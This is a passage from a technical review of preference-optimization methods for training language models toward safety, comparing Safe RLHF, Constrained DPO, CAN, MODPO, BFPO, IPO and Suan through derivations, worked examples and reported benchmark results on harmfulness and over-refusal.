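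A larger d leaves less room for this, but the remaining share of unsafe answers still depends on how widely the costs vary. Even the limit on the average may fail in practice, because training uses only a sample of prompts and answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of meeting its limit, and adds a test that bounds the chance of failure. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the RAD method replaces the limit on the average with a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

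### Relabelling the pairs with Constrained DPO

Liu and colleagues keep Safe RLHF's limit but replace the reinforcement learning with DPO. For a fixed λ, the combined score of an answer is

r_λ(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ c(x, y).

The combined score r_λ is an ordinary reward, so the closed-form solution behind DPO applies to it, and the ideal model is proportional to π_ref × exp(r_λ/β). But the original preference labels don't reflect the combined score, so Constrained DPO scores both answers in each pair and draws a new label, in which answer 1 wins with probability σ( r_λ(x, y₁) − r_λ(x, y₂) ). It then runs ordinary DPO on the new labels.

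If the compliant answer to the prompt about becoming a serial killer scores 3 higher than the refusal on reward and 5 higher on cost, its lead in the combined score is 3 − 5λ. At λ = 0.4 the lead is 1, so the compliant answer still wins 73 per cent of the draws. At λ = 0.6 the two answers are level, and at λ = 1 the compliant answer wins only 12 per cent, so the value of λ decides which answer DPO will favour.

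Once DPO has finished, Liu and colleagues generate answers with the new model, measure their average cost, and update the price:

λ_new = λ_old + η × ( average cost − limit ).

They then relabel the pairs and train again. After a set number of rounds, they keep the model with the highest reward among those that met the limit. The procedure needs a full DPO run for each value of λ. It also needs a reward model and a cost model, which ordinary DPO was designed to avoid. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the reliance on these scorers as a limitation, but they describe the method as light because it needs only one GPU with 40 GB of memory.

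Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 15,000 entries from BeaverTails and set the limit on average cost at zero. The table gives the mean scores on 2,000 test prompts, with five answers to each. The last column is a rough estimate of the share of answers with a cost above zero. It assumes that costs are normally distributed and that the spread they report is a standard deviation.

| Model | Mean reward | Mean cost | Spread of cost | Estimated share above zero (%) |
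|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 | 71 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 | 75 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 | 13 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 | 22 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 | 49 |

Liu and colleagues call the model with λ = 0.4 optimal because it has the highest reward of the models that meet the limit. But its average cost is so close to zero, and its costs vary so widely, that roughly half of its answers are probably unsafe. That estimate could be some way off, since real costs are unlikely to be exactly normal, but the example shows that a model can keep its average cost below zero and still give many unsafe answers. Liu and colleagues note that their objective takes little account of the spread of costs.

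The model with λ = 1 looks more useful. Its mean cost is close to Safe RLHF's, and its mean reward is 2.5 points higher. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the Safe RLHF model started from Alpaca-7B, which is built on an older base model.

### Solving for λ before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* how to work out the right λ before training, using only answers from the reference model. This avoids training a new model for each λ. They call the approach CAN, for constrained alignment via dualisation.

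Let s be an answer's safety score, which is its cost with the sign reversed. Huang and colleagues require the trained model's average safety score to exceed the reference model's by at least b. With h = s − (the reference model's average s) − b, they choose the λ ≥ 0 that minimises

D(λ) = β × average over prompts of log( average over reference answers of exp( (r + λh)/β ) ).

This function is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Its slope at any λ is the average of h under the ideal model for that λ, which is the safety improvement that model would achieve minus the improvement required. If the limit affects the solution, the slope is zero where the ideal model just meets the limit. One can estimate the slope without any training by averaging h over the reference model's answers, giving more weight to those with a high combined score.

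Suppose, for example, that the reference model has two possible answers to a harmful prompt and gives each half the time. The compliant answer has reward 1 and safety score −1, and the refusal has reward 0 and safety score +1. The refusal's combined score exceeds the compliant answer's by 2λ − 1, so the ideal model refuses with probability σ((2λ − 1)/β). If the developer wants an average safety score of 0.6, the model must refuse 80 per cent of the time, which requires λ = 0.57 when β = 0.1.

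The example also shows how sensitive the refusal rate on a single prompt can be to λ. The ideal model refuses 27 per cent of the time at λ = 0.45 and 73 per cent at λ = 0.55. The change is more gradual over a whole dataset, because the model switches from mostly answering to mostly refusing at a different value of λ for each prompt.

Huang and colleagues turn this calculation into two training methods:

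- MoCAN uses a reward model and a safety model. It scores the reference model's answers, solves for λ, relabels pairs by r + λs, and runs DPO once.
- PeCAN needs only helpfulness and safety comparisons. It first trains one model on each set of labels with DPO, then uses their log-probabilities in place of the scorers.

PeCAN relies on the same identity as DPO itself, in which β log(π/π_ref) equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Its combined score is

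β log( π_help/π_ref ) + λ β log( π_safe/π_ref ).

The constants cancel within a pair, so this score should rank the two answers as the true rewards would, but only if both DPO models have reached their ideal form. Huang and colleagues found that the models' log-probabilities predicted human preferences less reliably than trained scorers did, and they cite this as one reason PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN in their experiments. PeCAN also has to train three language models instead of one to avoid using scorers.

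Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Alpaca-7B with the 30,000-entry PKU-SafeRLHF data. To solve for λ, they sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. About 600 prompts would have been enough, but with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, the calculation tended to overestimate λ, especially when the safety requirement was strict. Each training run took about 15 hours on one GPU.

The calculation predicted MoCAN's results well. At λ = 0.75, it predicted a safety improvement of 2.82 points, and the trained model's improvement had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.49 to 3.07. At λ = 2, the prediction was 5.39 and the interval was 5.00 to 5.39. The prediction fell outside the interval for two of the eight values of λ, and both times the model was safer than predicted. The agreement is partly due to the test design, because the same cost model labelled the training pairs and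 measured the improvement.

### What happened when a rival group changed λ

Kim and colleagues later used Huang and colleagues' public code to run both methods as a comparison for SafeDPO. They trained on the same data from the same starting model, but scored the results with their own choice of reward and cost models. Helpfulness is on the scale used for SafeDPO, where ordinary DPO trained on helpfulness labels scores 10.

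| Method | λ | Harmless ratio (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeCAN | 0.15 | 48.4 | 5.35 |
| PeCAN | 1.0 | 87.9 | 0.85 |
| PeCAN | 3.2 | 90.6 | 0.61 |
| MoCAN | 0.1 | 40.5 | 5.97 |
| MoCAN | 0.5 | 40.1 | 6.51 |
| MoCAN | 0.9 | 45.1 | 6.02 |
| MoCAN | 2.0 | 49.8 | 5.97 |

Raising λ in PeCAN trades helpfulness for harmlessness, as expected, but most of the change happens between λ = 0.15 and λ = 1. Over that range, harmlessness rises by 39.5 percentage points and helpfulness falls by 4.5 points. Tripling λ from 1 to 3 changes little, perhaps because the safety score already decides most of the labels. A developer who wanted a balance between the extremes would have to try values below 1, where Kim and colleagues tested only 0.15.

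MoCAN changes little as λ increases. A twentyfold increase raises its harmless ratio by about 9 points and leaves its helpfulness almost constant. This contradicts the results of Huang and colleagues, whose MoCAN models improved by about 6.4 points on the safety score between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2. The equivalent change on Kim and colleagues' cost model is only 1.4 points.

Some of the difference comes from the evaluators, but probably not all of it. Kim and colleagues scored several other models with both cost models, and the scores from Huang and colleagues' evaluator were only about 1.4 times as spread out as those from the other. A MoCAN model might also do better on the cost model that labelled its training data than on any other. However, Huang and colleagues also used GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, and it also rated the models with larger λ as safer and less helpful.

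The flat MoCAN result is therefore weak evidence against the method. Kim and colleagues were testing competitors to SafeDPO, and they report the values of λ but not the other settings of these runs. The same caution applies to PeCAN, which at its safest was less harmless and less helpful than SafeDPO. Huang and colleagues might have found better settings for it.

### MODPO and the second reward as a margin

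Constrained DPO and CAN use the combined score to choose the winner of each pair. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) introduced MODPO, which keeps the original labels and adds the second goal to the loss. The combined reward is a weighted average, w × (helpfulness) + (1 − w) × (safety), with w between 0 and 1.

The loss follows from the same steps as DPO. Let u be the winner's lead over the loser in helpfulness reward and v its lead in safety reward. At the optimum, the log-ratio gap g satisfies

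βg = w u + (1 − w) v.

A trained reward model supplies v, but u is unknown. Solving for u and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

loss = −log σ( ( βg − (1 − w) v ) / w ).

At w = 1, MODPO is ordinary DPO on the helpfulness labels. As w falls, the preferred answer's lead in safety score acts as a margin, so the loss requires a larger gap between the two answers when the preferred one is also safer and a smaller gap when it is less safe. MODPO needs a reward model for every goal except the one whose labels appear in the loss, so two goals require one reward model. The developer sets w by hand and trains one model for each value, and the resulting models form a trade-off frontier. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* presents the method as equivalent in theory to reinforcement learning on the weighted reward, and more efficient in practice.

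The equivalence depends on having enough labels. Suppose annotators preferred the compliant answer to the serial-killer prompt, and the safety model scores it 4 points below the refusal, so v = −4. With w = 0.5 and a gap of zero, the expression inside σ is 4, and the pair's gradient weight is 0.018 instead of DPO's 0.5. Dividing by w doubles the update, but it is still tiny. The update also still favours the compliant answer, however much higher the safety model scores the refusal.

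When each pair has only one label, the push towards the refusal has to come from other pairs, as with Nguyen and colleagues' penalty on unsafe answers. A developer can avoid this problem by using the safety labels in the loss and a helpfulness model for the margin, but then a strong helpfulness lead can only weaken a safety label, not reverse it. Relabelling by the combined score can make either answer the winner.

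### BFPO's joint label

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, combine the two goals in the label without any trained scorer. Their method, BFPO, uses the same inputs as SafeDPO. Here the "winner" is always the more helpful answer, whether or not it is safe. Each pair gets the label

L = 1.5 × safe(winner) − 0.5 × safe(loser) − α,

where safe(y) is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and α is a constant shift. The loss then pulls the log-ratio gap towards a target proportional to the label:

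loss = ( g − L/τ )².

The constant τ has the same role as β in DPO. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, α = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, there are four possible targets:

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Label L | Target gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.0 | 100 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 | 50 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 | −50 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1.0 | −100 |

A negative target trains the model to favour the less helpful answer. BFPO therefore reverses the serial-killer pair, as SafeDPO does. The methods differ when both answers are unsafe, as with the two explanations of how to break into a government database. SafeDPO drops these pairs, while BFPO trains the model to favour the less helpful answer because the more helpful one would do more damage if misused.

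BFPO's squared loss also limits how far each pair can push the model. The push weakens as the gap approaches its target and reverses if the gap overshoots, whereas in SafeDPO a safe–unsafe pair keeps widening the gap indefinitely, though ever more weakly.

### Why the shift α matters

The four targets cannot all hold at once. Suppose answers A and B are safe, C is unsafe, and A is more helpful than B, which is more helpful than C. The targets put A 50 nats above B and B 100 nats above C, which would put A 150 nats above C, but the target for A and C is only 100. Minimising the squared loss produces a compromise in which each answer's position depends on its average label against all the others.

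Zhang and colleagues tested the compromise on four artificial answers, numbered from most to least helpful. Answers 1 and 3 were safe. BFPO learned the order 1, 3, 4, 2, with both safe answers first and the more helpful unsafe answer last. The test also included DPO and IPO, a related method that, like BFPO, uses a squared loss. Both ranked the answers by helpfulness, as expected, because Zhang and colleagues gave them only the helpfulness labels.

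With other mixtures of answers, the compromise can rank an unsafe answer above a safe one unless α is large enough. Suppose 80 per cent of answers to a prompt are safe and every pair is equally likely to appear. Without the shift, the most helpful unsafe answer has an average label of −0.4 against the others, while the least helpful safe answer has −0.7. The unsafe answer ranks higher, even though the label for that pair favours the safe one. With α = 0.5, the average falls to −0.9 for the unsafe answer and rises to −0.2 for the safe one, so the safe answer ranks higher. At this value of α, every safe answer ranks above every unsafe one, whatever the mixture.

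Zhang and colleagues prove that BFPO's label corresponds to a reward that multiplies safety by helpfulness, after adding a constant to each. A gain in helpfulness therefore raises the reward more when the answer is safe. BFPO has no λ that a developer could adjust to move along the frontier, although changing α or the two coefficients in the label would have a similar effect.

### BFPO on Mistral-7B

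For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B on example answers, then on 30,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, and 30,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF. They treated every UltraFeedback answer as safe, so each of those pairs had a target of 50 nats. Each batch contained equal numbers of helpfulness and safety pairs.

The baselines that combine the two datasets use what Zhang and colleagues call a naive mix, in which the preferred answer is the more helpful one in the helpfulness data and the safer one in the safety data. Another baseline uses reinforcement learning with a publicly available reward model that scores answers for both helpfulness and safety.

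The helpfulness measure is AlpacaEval 2.0, a win rate on general instructions. Average safety is the mean of two scores. One comes from tests of whether the model recognises bias, toxicity or unethical conduct, and the other is the share of harmless answers to prompts that try to elicit harm. The table shows the harmless share separately because the recognition score varied only between 56 and 60 per cent.

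| Training | AlpacaEval (%) | Harmless answers (%) | Average safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 10.99 | 62.94 | 60.99 |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34 | 96.91 | 76.66 |
| DPO, naive mix | 14.71 | 39.71 | 49.03 |
| IPO, naive mix | 13.15 | 89.76 | 74.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.83 | 64.88 | 61.71 |
| BFPO | 13.33 | 95.24 | 77.16 |
| BFPO, α = 0 | 12.76 | 92.87 | 75.98 |
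| BFPO, α = 0, random batches | 15.59 | 88.76 | 74.45 |

BFPO is nearly as safe as the model trained on safety data alone, and its AlpacaEval score is three times as high. Reinforcement learning brought little improvement, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a reward model that could not distinguish clearly enough between the answers.

For DPO on the naive mix, adding 30,000 safety pairs unexpectedly reduced the share of harmless answers from 62.9 to 39.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues explain that training on a mixture tends to favour the helpfulness data, but this does not explain why the model became less safe than one trained with no safety pairs. The helpfulness-only model is Zephyr-7B-beta, which other researchers trained and released, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. The DPO baseline may also have needed different settings.

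Zhang and colleagues also compare BFPO with two published models aligned by reinforcement learning on far more data. The final Safe RLHF model, trained on 300,000 examples, scored 1.00 on AlpacaEval and 71.80 on average safety. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, trained on 1 million examples, scored 7.60 and 73.80. Both started from older base models than Mistral-7B, so the gap between their AlpacaEval scores and BFPO's is weak evidence about the training methods.

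### How much of the gain comes from the squared loss?

When both were trained on the same naive mix, IPO's average safety was 25.1 points higher than DPO's. BFPO's was only 3.1 points higher than IPO's. On these figures, replacing DPO's loss with a squared one, without a joint label, accounts for about 90 per cent of BFPO's lead over DPO. If the DPO baseline is unusually poor, any sound method would have shown a large gain over it.

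BFPO's remaining advantage shows more clearly in the answers themselves. IPO gave harmful answers to 10.2 per cent of the prompts designed to elicit them, and BFPO to 4.8 per cent. The ablations suggest that this difference comes from balanced batches and the shift. Without either, BFPO was about as safe as IPO, though it scored 2.4 points higher on AlpacaEval. Balancing the batches, which had been random, reduced harmful answers from 11.2 to 7.1 per cent, and restoring the shift then reduced them to 4.8 per cent.

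The effect of balanced batches is surprising, because the two datasets were the same size. Random sampling would already draw half of each batch from each dataset on average, so balancing removes only the variation between batches. Balancing also lowered the AlpacaEval score from 15.59 to 12.76. Zhang and colleagues conclude that balanced batches ease the conflict between the goals, but the figures look more like a move along the trade-off frontier or ordinary variation between training runs.

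In a second experiment, which gives the joint label a larger role, Zhang and colleagues had Zephyr-7B-beta answer 9,000 harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF twice each. A classifier labelled the answers for safety, and another model ranked them for helpfulness. They then trained Zephyr further on about 1,500 prompts that had produced harmful answers. The share of harmless answers rose from 62.9 per cent to 74.4 with DPO, 72.8 with IPO and 88.8 with BFPO.

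IPO did no better than DPO here, so the squared loss cannot explain BFPO's lead. The joint label is the most likely cause, especially if many pairs contained two harmful answers, because BFPO then trains the model to prefer the less helpful one. But the same classifier labelled the training answers and judged the final ones, which favours a method that uses its labels directly. The helpfulness scores are even less reliable. BFPO scored 14.41 on AlpacaEval, while DPO, IPO and reinforcement learning all scored exactly 13.07, which is an unlikely coincidence for three separately trained models.

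## Regularisation and the shape of the loss

Much of BFPO's lead over DPO seems to come from replacing the logistic loss with a squared one, which gives each preference pair a finite target. In practice, DPO's β is poor at limiting how far the model moves from the reference model, although in theory it makes such a target unnecessary by penalising that movement.

### Why β does not cap the gap

DPO's ideal gap is the log-odds of the annotators' preference divided by β, which is finite only if annotators disagree. With one label per pair, the winner has every recorded vote, so the log-odds are infinite, and dividing by any β leaves them infinite. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) conclude that the ideal model then gives the loser zero probability, however strong the KL penalty is meant to be. SafeDPO's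 swaps deliberately make the recorded preference unanimous for every safe–unsafe pair.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also suggest why RLHF suffers less from the problem. A separate reward model would have to assign infinite rewards to fit such labels perfectly, but in practice it underfits and assigns finite ones. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this unintended regularisation. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the warning that DPO may be under-regularised and settle on a single answer.

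β controls how large the gap g must be before a pair's gradient weight, σ(−βg), becomes small. The weight falls to 5 per cent at a gap of about 3 nats when β = 1, 29 nats when β = 0.1, and 294 nats when β = 0.01. A small β therefore keeps every pair influencing training for longer. The final model also depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps, since the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

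*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) varied β on two 7-billion-parameter models and measured the quality of their answers to general instructions. Weakening the constraint generally improved the answers, until it became too weak. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets a separate β for each pair instead of searching for one good value. At every step, the method estimates how the model would behave under a slightly larger and a slightly smaller β, picks a value for the pair, and carries the batch average into the next step. This changes how fast each pair's influence fades, but the loss still has no finite optimum for a pair whose winner is certain.

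### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to what DPO maximises. They write a general objective,

maximise (average of Ψ(P(y beats y′))) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the model in training, y′ comes from whatever model produced the data, and τ plays the part of β. DPO corresponds to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), which goes to infinity as q approaches 1. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q instead, so the most that any answer can earn is 1. At the optimum, the gap between two answers can then never exceed 1/τ.

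To get a loss for single labels, IPO looks at each pair in both orders. With the winner first, the squared error pulls the gap towards 1/τ, and with the loser first it pulls the gap towards zero. The best compromise is halfway:

loss = ( g − 1/(2τ) )².

The target is 5 nats for τ = 0.1 and 50 nats for τ = 0.01. A gap of 5 nats multiplies the odds of the winner against the loser by about 148, and a gap of 50 nats multiplies them by about 5 × 10²¹. If the whole gap came from making a 100-token harmful answer less likely, each token would keep on average 95 per cent of its probability with the 5-nat gap and 61 per cent with the 50-nat gap.

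*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses a form of IPO for safety training and gives the same reason, that DPO's unbounded reward can overwhelm the KL term. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends IPO to problems with an explicit constraint, such as a minimum level of safety.

For safety, though, a finite target can be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still rank it wrongly. This happens whenever the reference model favours the loser by more than 1/(2τ) nats, so τ limits how strong a harmful preference IPO can reverse. If the reference model again gives a harmful answer 1,000 times the probability of a refusal, the harmful answer starts 6.9 nats ahead. With τ = 0.1, training that hits its target exactly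 leaves the harmful answer almost seven times as likely as the refusal, whereas with τ = 0.01 the refusal ends up 43 nats ahead.

### How the preferred answer can become less likely

A limit on the gap does not limit either answer's probability. Suppose the gap for a pair reaches 50 nats. The winner's log-probability may have risen by 25 and the loser's fallen by 25, or the winner's may have fallen by 20 and the loser's by 70. DPO and IPO assign the same loss to both outcomes because each loss depends only on the gap. In the second case, both answers have become less likely, so some other answer must have become more likely. This fall in the winner's probability is called likelihood displacement.

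Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, reproduced the fall in the preferred answer's probability in a simple setting, with one prompt and single-token answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They found similar results with IPO.

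Razin and colleagues explain why training can lower the winner's probability by looking at the vectors with which a model represents tokens. An update on a pair moves the model in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. When the two answers mean nearly the same thing, most of what their vectors share cancels out. The remaining direction may have little to do with the winner's meaning, and the tokens that lie in that direction gain probability, including some that mean the opposite. With longer answers, the same thing happens through the model's internal representation of each partial text. Razin and colleagues used this explanation to develop a similarity score for pairs, which was a good predictor of which training examples would lower the winner's probability.

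Safety data contain many such pairs. Razin and colleagues started with two models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt and was then trained with DPO, with refusals as the preferred answers. In more than 70 per cent of the pairs, both answers were refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B. The training used no helpfulness data, so a conflict between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the loss of safety.

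The simplest remedy adds a likelihood term, −log π(w|x), to the loss. Its gradient raises the winner's probability regardless of the loser's. In these experiments, the term prevented the fall in refusals. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar answers raised refusals further. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant answers, did damage, while pairs with one of each tended to score as less similar. These results give a practical reason for SafeDPO to drop pairs with two unsafe answers, though it keeps pairs with two safe answers, which can also be near-duplicates.

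### Suan's penalty on each answer

Another remedy keeps each answer's probability near its starting value, instead of constraining only the difference between the answers. Cherednichenko and Klypa's method, Suan, does this. They argue that training almost never reaches the optimum of its loss, so the gradient along the way matters more than the theoretical solution. They therefore choose the gradient first and derive a two-term loss from it.

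The preference term is

L_P = −log σ( log π(w|x) − log π(l|x) + τ ),

where τ is a constant unrelated to IPO's. Unlike DPO, this term compares the two answers under the current model alone. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little weight from the first step, whereas DPO starts every pair at one half. With τ = 1, a pair has a weight of 0.997 if the harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely as the refusal, 0.27 if the two are equally likely, and 0.0004 if the refusal is 1,000 times as likely. Cherednichenko and Klypa call τ a preference margin, but its sign is the opposite of SafeDPO's Δ. A larger τ makes training ease off sooner.

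The second term penalises drift on the winner and the loser separately:

L_R = sum over both answers of log cosh( ½ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ).

The regularisation term L_R is zero when an answer's probability matches the reference model's and grows as the probability moves away in either direction. If both answers' probabilities fall below the reference by the same factor, the DPO loss doesn't change, but L_R increases. The gradient for each answer levels off at one half, so a single answer that has drifted far from the reference cannot dominate the update. The full loss is L_P + βL_R, where L_P is the preference loss.

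Here a larger β does keep the model closer to its starting point. In the earlier example, the harmful answer starts out 1,000 times as likely as the refusal. If training can move the two log-probabilities freely, then with β = 0.1 the two terms balance when the refusal is about seven times as likely as the harmful answer. With β = 1, they balance while the harmful answer is still about twice as likely as the refusal. Both balance points are finite even though the refusal is preferred in every comparison.

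The preference term is sensitive to length, because long texts are less probable than short ones. If each token lowers the log-probability by 1 nat on average, a 50-token refusal has a log-probability 150 nats higher than a 200-token harmful answer. Suan then gives that pair practically no weight, even if the model usually complies with the request, because the probability of complying is spread over a vast number of different long answers. DPO avoids this by subtracting the reference model's log-odds.

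#### The β sweep

Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Llama 3.1 with Suan, DPO and SafeDPO, using the same series of β values for each. At β = 0.01, the quality of the DPO model's answers collapsed, and its rate of unsafe answers was no longer meaningful. Changing β in DPO and SafeDPO did not predictably limit how far the model drifted from the reference model. With Suan, a larger β always kept the model closer to the reference. At every value tested, the Suan model refused fewer harmless requests and gave more helpful answers than the other two.

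The sweep is good evidence that Suan is easier to control, but the same β has different effects in Suan and DPO. In DPO, a β of 0.01 extends the range over which each preference pair affects training to hundreds of nats. In Suan, it weakens the penalty but doesn't change the preference term, whose effect fades within a few nats.

In a separate run on Gemma-2, the winners' likelihood fell sharply under DPO and SafeDPO, while Suan's penalty largely prevented this.

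#### Results on eight models

In their main experiment, Cherednichenko and Klypa used the base versions of eight models: Mistral NeMo (12B parameters), Falcon3 (7B), Llama 3.1 (8B), Gemma-2 (9B), Qwen-3 (8B), Yi-1.5 (9B), DeepSeek (7B) and OLMo-3 (7B). They fine-tuned each on about 52,000 example answers from the Alpaca dataset before preference training. The table averages the results over the eight models. The figure for unsafe answers is the mean over four sets of harmful prompts, and quality is the mean score from 1 to 5 that a judge model gave on three sets of ordinary instructions. OR-Bench, like XSTest, measures over-refusal.

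| Training | Unsafe answers (%) | Refused on XSTest (%) | Refused on OR-Bench (%) | Quality (1–5) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.8 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 4.05 | 59.0 |
| DPO | 6.1 | 25.3 | 31.7 | 3.69 | 54.6 |
| IPO | 26.1 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 3.98 | 58.3 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6 | 17.7 | 20.6 | 2.70 | 49.9 |
| Suan | 11.7 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.16 | 57.7 |

Models trained with Suan refuse about as few harmless requests as those trained with IPO and give fewer than half as many unsafe answers. Compared with DPO, Suan avoids most of the over-refusal and loss of quality but leads to nearly twice as many unsafe answers. The abstract's claim of "superior safety alignment" is therefore wrong if it means fewer unsafe answers. Many developers would still prefer Suan's balance of safety and helpfulness, and no method in the table beats Suan on every measure.

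Its quality score is slightly higher than that of fine-tuning alone, which is unusual for safety training. This may be because the safe answers in PKU-SafeRLHF are better written than those in Alpaca. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's older dataset, every method scored lower on quality, but the order of the methods stayed the same.

The comparison favours Suan in one respect, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned only their own method, using Llama 3.1 and three of the benchmarks that also appear in the results. The tuning probably mattered little, at least for τ, since the helpfulness score varied only between 4.51 and 4.60 across five values from 0.5 to 3. The same model scored 4.60 in the tuning run and 4.46 in the main results with what appear to be the same settings, so the variation between runs is larger than the effect of τ.

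### Eleven losses on Falcon 11B

An older experiment compares more losses on a single model. In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) started from Falcon 11B, already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and trained a separate version with each of eleven losses. All the versions were trained on the same 47,077 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, with the safer answer as the winner. A classifier, Llama Guard 3, then labelled each version's answers to about 14,000 harmful prompts from the ALERT benchmark. IFEval measures whether a model obeys checkable instructions, such as a word limit.

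| Loss | Safe answers on ALERT (%) | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.4 | 0.387 |
| ORPO | 66.4 | – |
| SPPO | 95.1 | 0.380 |
| NCA | 98.0 | 0.371 |
| KTO | 98.7 | 0.363 |
| DPO | 99.3 | 0.373 |
| AOT, paired | 99.8 | 0.351 |
| EXO | 99.8 | 0.351 |
| AOT | 99.8 | 0.360 |
| SLiC | 99.8 | 0.360 |
| Robust DPO | 99.9 | 0.387 |
| IPO | 99.9 | 0.274 |

ORPO, the only loss that barely changed safety, has no reference model and combines ordinary fine-tuning on the safe answer with a preference term. SPPO gives each answer its own finite target, one above the reference model's log-probability and one below it. NCA adds a penalty for raising either answer above its reference probability. SPPO and NCA both restrain the answers individually, as Suan does, and they produced somewhat less safe models than DPO. SLiC stops widening the gap once it reaches 1/β, yet its models were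 among the safest, so a finite stopping point does not by itself prevent strong safety training.

Alami and colleagues recommend NCA as the best balance and report that improving safety reduced general ability, "particularly in math". The mathematics scores are too low to show this decline. The starting model solved 1.2 per cent of the problems, and the trained models solved between 0 and 1.5 per cent. IPO's IFEval score fell much more, from 0.387 to 0.274, while no other loss in the table lowered the IFEval score by more than 0.036. Robust DPO, which allows for some wrong labels, matched IPO's safety without lowering the IFEval score, so on these figures IPO's drop was avoidable.

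Most of the safety scores are also too close to the maximum to rank the losses. ALERT contains only harmful prompts, and a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent. Alami and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, so their results do not show how many harmless requests the safest models would refuse.

### Why IPO is safe in some experiments and weak in others

IPO's safety results seem contradictory. It was slightly safer than DPO on Falcon 11B and far safer in BFPO's main experiment, but much less safe in the comparison with Suan. The table converts all the results to the share of harmless answers.

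| Model and data | IPO's target gap | IPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 30,000 general and 30,000 safety pairs | 50 nats, if IPO used BFPO's τ of 0.01 | 89.8 | 39.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, about 1,500 harmful prompts | 50 nats, on the same assumption | 72.8 | 74.4 |
| Falcon 11B, 47,077 safety pairs | not reported | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Eight models, safe–unsafe pairs from about 27,000 entries | not reported | 73.9 | 93.9 |

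The first row is weak evidence for IPO because DPO did unusually badly there, and the second row shows no advantage for IPO. The main conflict is between the last two rows, where DPO did well both times and IPO only once.

Different targets would explain it. Cherednichenko and Klypa say they used published defaults but do not give the value of τ. If it was 0.1, the target was 5 nats, enough to reverse the model's preference for the harmful answer only where that preference was mild. That fits their other IPO results, in which quality and over-refusal were both close to the fine-tuned model's. It also fits the wide variation between models, because the effect of a small fixed target would depend on how strongly each starting model favoured harmful answers. IPO cut the average rate of unsafe answers from 46 to 11 per cent on Llama 3.1, but only from 31 to 26 per cent on Qwen-3. On Falcon 11B,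 the near-perfect safety and large loss in instruction-following suggest that training moved the model much further.

This remains a guess until someone varies τ on one model and one dataset. The software may also have differed. If a program averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, a target of 5 nats applies per token, so the total gap for 100-token answers is about 500 nats. The Falcon experiment also used more pairs, and the eight-model experiment trained only a small set of additional parameters for one epoch. Either difference could leave IPO further from its target in the eight-model experiment. The results do rule out a general verdict on IPO's safety that leaves out τ. Cherednichenko and Klypa call its safety gains marginal, but even at their setting it removed more than a third of the unsafe answers.

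### Weighting the winner and the loser separately

DPO raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one with equal weight, and both effects weaken together. Two groups studied the gradient and changed this behaviour, but their diagnoses are nearly opposite.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO does too little to teach refusal. Once the harmful answer has become unlikely, the gap is wide and the push towards the refusal fades, even if the refusal is no more probable than before. They split the loss in two:

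loss = −log π(s|x) − (2/β) log σ( −β log( π(h|x) / π_ref(h|x) ) ),

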